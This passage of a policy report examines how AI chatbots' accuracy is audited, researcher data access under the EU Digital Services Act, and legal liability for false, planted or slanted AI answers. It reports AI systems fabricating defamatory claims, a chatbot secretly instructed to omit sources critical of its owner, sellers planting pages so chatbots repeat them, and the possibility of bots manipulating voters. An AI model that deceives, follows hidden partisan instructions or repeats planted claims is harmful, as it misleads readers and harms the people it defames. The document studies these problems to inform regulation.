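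NPR's test had 30 questions, two about each of 15 false stories. If a chatbot debunked the story in 75% of its answers and the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so its true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. But a chatbot that debunks a story in one answer will probably debunk it in the other. With a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, the 30 questions provide as much information as 20 independent ones, and the margin grows to 19 points. If the answers in each pair always matched, the margin would be 22 points.

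NPR's figure of three-quarters is an average over 180 answers from six chatbots, but those answers cover only 15 stories. If the 12 answers about each story had a correlation of 0.5, all 180 would provide about as much information as 28 independent answers, and the margin of error would still be about 16 points. Comparisons between systems are more reliable than these margins suggest, because the chatbots and search engines were tested on the same stories, so an unusually hard set would have lowered all their scores.

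A large sample makes an error rate more precise, but only for the kind of question sampled. Oumi's 4,326 searches give its 9% error rate a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but they covered only difficult trivia questions.

### Published prompts, code and reports

When a company publishes its system prompt, outsiders can test the effect of particular instructions, as the New York Times did with Grok. But they can't tell from the published prompt whether the company left out other instructions or changed the answers through post-training.

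Even an accurate prompt may not be enough to reproduce the public product. Wang and colleagues added system prompts circulating online to the questions they asked through the developer interface. This made the answers about as inconsistent as the public chatbot's, but the average difference in accuracy between the interface and the chatbot, regardless of which did better, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Some of the prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so this is not a fair test of prompts that companies publish themselves.

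Published source code has a similar limitation. X released the code for its feed a few months before Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, but the researchers still had to collect real feeds to find out that the algorithm promoted conservative posts. Source code can show how an algorithm combines its predictions of likes and replies, but those predictions come from models trained on users' behaviour. A feed can therefore have a political slant even if its code never mentions politics. Outsiders also have no simple way to confirm that the company is running the code it published.

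Companies could fill some of these gaps with their own evaluations, which can use real conversations and searches. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that Google disputed Oumi's results without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures of its own.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, along with outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Their outlet built a tool that lets AI assistants search the reports and link to the relevant pages. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems, complained in 2025 that Google said it had assessed the risks of AI Overviews but left the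 details "mysterious".

### Researcher access under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data they would otherwise have to reconstruct. They may use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. Paragraph 12 covers public data, and paragraph 4 covers companies' internal data.

#### Public data

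Researchers have had a right to public data since 2023, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evidence that platforms delay or refuse requests. Bruns's Snurblog reported in March 2026 that X had rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters. When the European Commission fined X, it found that charging researchers for access, particularly without an alternative, was an unlawful restriction, according to Tech Policy Press. It also found that X could not reject researchers just because they had no institutional affiliation. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

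Approval to use a platform's official research tools doesn't guarantee complete data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one automated account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended, then looked for them in those tools. They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

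The Instagram figure is out of date. Meta's tool used to exclude accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which left out 49% of the posts. Meta has since lowered the limit to 100 followers, which would leave out only 2.5%. Deleted and hidden posts are a harder problem. By early March 2025, only 54% of the political posts from TikTok were still online, compared with 79% of the others. A researcher who collects data after an election could miss many of the most relevant posts, even with full access to those still online. Automated accounts and browser extensions avoid this by saving posts as they appear.

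The research tools also omit details that platforms send to users' browsers. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 pieces of information in the browser and 100 in the research tool. They guessed from the names of the data fields that the missing information included signs that Meta had detected AI-made content or limited a post's reach.

#### Internal data

Applications for internal data opened in October 2025. Researchers must belong to a research institution, keep the data secure, ask only for what they need and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on requests to companies established in Ireland, which include most of the large platforms.

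Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, report that their team applied on the first day to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team's members all worked full time at universities, but they had not proved that they were eligible researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, but they had also applied before regulators published much of their guidance.

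National regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, almost eleven months after applications opened, Bruns reported that none had succeeded. Some delay is reasonable for a new procedure that involves sensitive data. A longer-lasting difficulty is that researchers must justify exactly which data they need, and *Puppets or partners?* points out that they may not know enough about a company's internal records to do so. Companies must publish data catalogues to help, but Bruns describes those published so far as highly superficial.

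AlgorithmWatch's request shows what the procedure could add. In the first week, AlgorithmWatch asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google reading AI summaries. Outsiders can only estimate these numbers, though Google could count the clicks. For example, Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

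Researchers will soon be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT. The Commission classified it as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. A good first request would be a sample of the questions users ask about elections or health, which would show whether auditors' test questions are typical.

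### Does transparency help manipulators?

If a platform announced that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, spammers would write posts that provoke replies. If Google explained exactly how it picks pages for AI summaries, someone selling a fake supplement could write a page to match. Ordinary readers would probably never look at either explanation, so people with something to sell could gain the most.

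However, manipulators can already learn a lot by trial and error. They can publish a page, ask a chatbot about it and rewrite the page until the chatbot uses it. Guerra and colleagues changed AI answers without inside information, and so did the Cornell researchers. Secrecy may even hinder auditors more than manipulators, because a manipulator needs only one trick that works, while an auditor has to estimate how a system behaves across millions of questions.

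That reply is weaker for the signals that platforms use to catch fake accounts. A spammer who tests those signals loses an account with each failed attempt, so publishing them would remove a real deterrent. It makes sense to show them only to vetted researchers, roughly as Article 40 does for internal data. Secrecy is much harder to defend for instructions that favour the owner. Publishing Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources critical of Musk and Trump would not have helped spammers, but readers would have learned why those sources were missing.

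## What does the law require, and who is liable?

Few laws forbid an AI system from giving a false answer. A person defamed by an answer can sue, and courts in Germany and the US have begun to treat the company that runs the system as the author of what it writes. Readers misled by an answer about a war or an election usually have nobody to sue. The rules meant to protect them mostly require companies to make disclosures and assess risks.

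The example of the leaking chemical plant can illustrate four cases. In the first, an AI summary contains a false claim that the plant's manager was convicted of fraud. In the second, a chatbot repeats test results that the plant's owner invented and published. In the third, a chatbot's operator secretly instructs it to favour candidates who oppose stricter pollution rules. In the fourth, a campaign's bot uses invented facts to persuade residents to vote against those rules.

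| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| False summary about the manager | He can sue under national law, and German courts have been receptive | He can sue for defamation but must prove fault |
| Planted test results | The owner probably breaks consumer law, and the largest services must assess the risk | The owner probably breaks consumer law, and the chatbot company's position is unsettled |
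| Secret political instruction | No general ban, but the largest services must assess risks to elections | Probably protected speech, though federal agencies may refuse to buy the model |
| Bot that persuades with falsehoods | Illegal only if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | Mostly protected speech, though California requires some bots to identify themselves |

### A false summary about a person

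In January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's name and the word for "scam" produced an AI summary that began "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to companies that trap people in subscriptions. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), there was no such link, and the first page the summary cited never mentioned the publisher. On May 28, a regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

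German courts had long held search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend that protection to AI summaries. It reasoned that the summary used its own words and structure and made claims that weren't in any of the cited pages. If Google were not responsible for those claims, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because no website had made them. The court also thought people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries.

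Google argued that informed users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. Ding and colleagues' experiment supports the court, since participants rarely looked at where citations led.

The court rejected the complaint by the publisher and its subsidiary about one of the claims because neither summary had made it. They had complained to Google on February 2, and a similar summary still appeared on February 10, so the court did not have to decide whether a company is responsible before anyone complains. Security Management (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. It also reports that the court gave AI statements no free speech protection, which seems too strong. In PPC Land's more detailed account, the court gave Google's interest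 in free expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) is a little premature in seeing German courts converge on the view that a company "now owns what that system says". The Munich order is preliminary. A court in Frankfurt accepted such liability in principle but dismissed the case before it because the summary wasn't false. A court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose decision will carry much more weight.

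#### Does Section 230 protect AI answers?

An American plaintiff must first overcome Section 230, a 1996 law that bars treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as its provider. A company whose model writes a new sentence seems to fit that description, and Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reported that no court had explicitly extended the protection to AI output. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

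Two rulings by the same federal judge in California on March 24, 2026 suggest that Section 230 may not protect a platform when its AI helps write an advert, but may protect it when its algorithm only spreads the advert. Both cases concerned Facebook adverts that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims said that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained only that Meta's algorithm had spread the adverts, and he accepted the defence. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that the first ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material a model writes, but may still cover text it repeats word for word.

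The judge still dismissed the Bouck plaintiffs' case in June. They had argued that Meta's own false statements led them to buy shares, which made it a securities fraud case, and federal law bars people from bringing such cases under state law. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230, at least when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case. Higher courts could still disagree.

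#### Whose fault is a false answer?

The plaintiff then has to prove fault. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind. This test is hard to apply when no employee wrote or read the statement.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the first major defamation case, which the radio host Mark Walters brought after ChatGPT made false claims about him. One reason, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), was that the person who received the answer knew ChatGPT might make things up. Walters also argued that OpenAI had acted with malice because it knew its product sometimes invented facts, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this answer would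 probably be false.

In his suit against Google, the activist Robby Starbuck tried to fill that gap. He complained about 22 statements from August to October 2025, including claims that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Google did not argue that the statements were true. In July, the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Two letters from Starbuck had reached Google's legal department before the first of these statements, which could help him show that someone there knew about the problem and did nothing.

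Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's own output as evidence that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately designed it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while arguing that the chatbot produces false information. The objection is a good one, because a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as a conviction, and it usually has no access to such records. Adams accepted the statements for now because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, repeats the court's description of the theory as "sensational". At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of malice.

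The plant's manager would probably have an easier case, because most states let a private person win by proving negligence. Evidence of lost income would strengthen his case further. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes such a case, in which customers of Wolf River Electric cancelled contracts after Google told them that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, who had never sued it.

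Other answers are harder to judge because they exaggerate something true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts two suits by Sergii Grybniak, who had sold crypto tokens, as the eighth and ninth American suits over AI libel. A federal court found that he had sold unregistered securities, but it never ruled that he had committed fraud. Google's AI and Grok both said the court had ruled that he committed fraud. A reader who followed a link to the regulator's press release would have found the accusation of fraud and might well have thought it supported the answer.

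### A planted claim that a chatbot repeats

The owner who invents test results is the obvious person to blame. Consumer law in the EU and the US forbids businesses from deceiving customers, and since October 2024 a US rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials. That rule would probably cover a seller who poses as a satisfied customer on Reddit so that chatbots recommend the product. A foreign government that plants propaganda is much harder to hold liable.

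Anyone harmed could sue the page's owner, but the chatbot company's position is less clear. If the chatbot quotes the page, an American court might treat the claim as someone else's information. The Bouck ruling suggests that repeating the false claim in new words is risky, because the judge considered the wording of the adverts to be Meta's creation even though the scammers had supplied the idea. In Germany, the Munich court's point about the summary's own words would apply to the planted claim, but its points about invention would not.

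A false statement about water also doesn't defame anyone. If the resident drinks the water and falls ill, she may have a claim for her injury, though an American company would argue that its answer is protected speech. New EU rules hold manufacturers liable for defective software sold from December 9, 2026. But the preamble to those rules says that information is not itself a product, so it isn't clear that they cover a wrong answer from software that works as designed.

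The EU's Digital Services Act deals with such risks before anyone is harmed. Search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, public health and media pluralism, among other things, and pay for independent audits. In August, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in this group, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

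Lawyers had disagreed about whether a chatbot counts as a search engine when it writes answers instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it does, because the law should look at what the service is for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, so the classification leaves open whether OpenAI must also assess the risks of the chat function. They think it may have to, because the chat function may count as a "related system", but the Commission has not said so.

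The answer matters for planted claims, which can reach people through search or training. If ChatGPT finds the owner's page while answering, the new duties clearly apply. If it was trained on Chinese state media and repeats the government's view without searching, OpenAI could argue that the duties don't apply. In either case, the law requires OpenAI to manage the overall risk, not to get a particular answer right.

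### A secret political instruction

The First Amendment limits what the government can do about a slanted chatbot, because it protects private publishers' right to take sides. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority said that a platform also expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own content standards, but did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts two separate opinions in *Moody*, in which Justice Barrett noted that algorithms may receive First Amendment protection and Justice Alito was sceptical that moderation by AI does.

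Oddly, this could give an owner who deliberately promotes conservative posts a stronger claim to constitutional protection than an owner whose algorithm promotes them by accident because they get more replies.

A company that describes an AI answer as the company's own speech strengthens its First Amendment defence, but makes it harder for itself to claim under Section 230 that someone else provided the information.

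The federal government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt. The order would cover a secret instruction in a chatbot that an agency buys, but it does not protect people who use the same company's public chatbot.

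The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology that distorts answers, and names no conservative counterpart. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to worry more about liberal slant than conservative slant, and it may not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else.

EU law does not ban political slant either. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria their ranking algorithms use, and the largest services must offer a version not based on profiling. A system prompt may not count as a ranking criterion, but an instruction to favour some candidates could count as a risk to elections that the largest services must assess. The option to avoid profiling may help less than legislators hoped. Gauthier and colleagues switched users of X to a chronological feed and found no measurable change in the users'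 opinions.

### A bot that persuades with falsehoods

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation as such. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
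4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Act's third condition, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The campaign's bot clearly meets the first condition. It probably meets the second, since inventing facts to win an argument is a deceptive technique. The third is less certain. In the US election experiment, talking to a chatbot changed the voting intentions of about two in a hundred people, and a regulator could not easily identify them. The fourth condition, significant harm, is the main obstacle. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes such harm as physical, psychological, financial or economic. A changed vote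 fits none of these categories, although a regulator might argue that unsafe water does.

Article 5 therefore fits a bot that talks someone out of cancer treatment or into a fake investment better than one that lies about politics. It also requires that the manipulation cause harm or be likely to, whereas Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation wrong even when it fails. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* illustrates this requirement with the Commission's example of subliminal techniques that encourage people to stop smoking, which are unlikely to cause significant harm.

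Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban requires intent to harm. According to Privacy World, the guidelines require the developer or operator to intend significant harm. But Article 5 covers a technique's "effect" as well as its objective, and under the Act's preamble, nobody need intend the harm. This wider reading fits the text better, and it would matter a great deal for a chatbot that learned to manipulate people during post-training without anyone planning it.

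#### Saying that a bot is a bot

Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and that AI-made text, images, audio and video carry marks that software can read. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made it. The same applies to AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

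These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed many of the Act's other rules, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026) notes that it left Article 50 largely untouched. The main exception gave systems already on the market until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks, under the agreement that Sidley (2026) describes. In June the Commission published a code of practice on how to comply. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) says independent experts wrote it. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey Article 50 either way.

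A campaign bot that discloses it is AI can comply with Article 50 and still make false claims about the water. Disclosure may not make those claims much less persuasive, since participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them.

California has had a narrower rule since 2019, which bars people from using a bot to influence someone's vote or sell them something while hiding that it is a bot. American law does little about the lies themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Fraud and defamation are exceptions, but a lie about pollution rules is usually neither.

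More than two dozen states have laws about deepfakes in elections, and courts have struck down some of them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's. The first required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and he found that Section 230 barred it. The second restricted people from distributing such content, which he found violated the First Amendment. That law allowed satire if it was labeled, so a court can strike down a law even when it gives speakers the option of disclosure.

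### China's labels and Britain's competition rules

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further than Article 50. AI-made content needs a noticeable label and hidden data in the file, and nobody may maliciously remove either. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden data and label anything that seems AI-made, which Article 50 does not require of them. The Chinese approach should catch more unlabelled fakes, but it requires platforms to inspect what everyone posts.

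China also regulates the answers. Rules from 2023 say that generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines the state. They also require companies to make answers more accurate. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing chatbots, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of one set of questions, which it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system. A chatbot therefore cannot pass by refusing every political question, and has to give acceptable answers about the system. These rules probably explain some of the refusals that NewsGuard recorded in Chinese chatbots.

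Britain has treated AI summaries as a competition problem. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, such as AI Overviews, without penalising them in the ordinary results. Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately. It has nine months to comply and must report its progress every six months for the first year. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in these features. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank results objectively and without discrimination, including in AI features.

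The attribution rule concerns whether sources support an answer, and Oumi found that support lacking in more than half of Google's correct answers. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) says the regulator wants users to be able to check whether an answer is true. An official enforcing the rule has to decide only whether Google has represented the publisher's page accurately, not whether the answer is true.

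The opt-out could make AI summaries less accurate, because they will have worse pages to draw on if reputable news organisations withdraw and propaganda sites do not. But the CMA expects publishers to use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate payment, which would support better journalism. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how many publishers leave.

### Would accuracy rules protect readers or governments?

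Through a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", the EBU and other media organisations demand that AI companies get permission before using news, pay fairly for it, and show where it came from. After its 2025 study, the EBU also urged regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. In the British consultation, the BBC and several newspapers asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and the use of their pages in answers. The CMA was not convinced that publishers needed finer controls, and it rejected a special complaints procedure for wrong attribution.

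Companies reply that their products are mostly accurate and help people find journalism. After the Munich ruling, Google said that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews provide accurate information. That may be true, but even a low error rate produces many errors across a very large number of summaries, and overall accuracy does not help the manager whose conviction was invented. Google had also announced its own opt-out for publishers in March, while the CMA was still consulting.

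Supporters of accuracy rules can point out that companies must already meet standards for products that may hurt people, and that readers cannot check thousands of answers themselves. Opponents worry about who would set the standard. A regulator that can fine a company for false answers about a war can also press it to repeat the government's version. This danger is more than hypothetical, since China's rules require both accuracy and loyalty in the same document.

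Governments can also invoke neutrality to challenge each other's rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". The federal government might see a state law meant to prevent discrimination as forcing a chatbot to lie.

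The danger is much smaller for questions like registration deadlines, which a court can check against a public document without taking a political side. A regulator could reasonably require chatbots to get such dates right or link to the election office. No equivalent document exists for neutrality, and Anthropic's test and the Washington Post's can produce opposite results for the same model. A government that enforced neutrality would first have to choose a test, and could choose one that suited it.

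### Narrower rules

Liability makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, but it helps only people who can show that an answer harmed them. It can also lead companies to block answers about a person entirely. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped replying when asked about certain people, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false answer. Blocking answers protects these people from false claims, but it also keeps readers from learning true things about them. Politicians with good lawyers could use legal threats to keep chatbots from giving accurate information about them.

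Rules that let users choose give governments less control over answers. A law could require companies to offer a button that turns off AI summaries, or to let people choose which kinds of sources a chatbot uses. But the people who need protection most may never change the settings, and a reader who doesn't know about a secret instruction has no reason to look for a way around it.

Disclosure is better suited to that case. A law could require companies to publish any instruction on how a chatbot should treat a candidate, party, owner or news source. Companies could still slant the answers, as long as they published the instructions for doing so. The rule would not cover slant introduced in post-training, and an American court might still block it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such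 as hate speech and disinformation.

A right to correction would help the plant's manager. EU data protection law already lets people demand that companies correct inaccurate personal data, although a developer cannot edit one fact in a language model as it would in a database. The Munich court noted that Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and a more workable version of the right would build on that. After a complaint, the company would have a few days to show that a cited page supports the claim or stop making it, including in answers to reworded questions. The government would not have to rule on whether the claim was true. But this right would not stop the invented test results, because the owner's page supports them.
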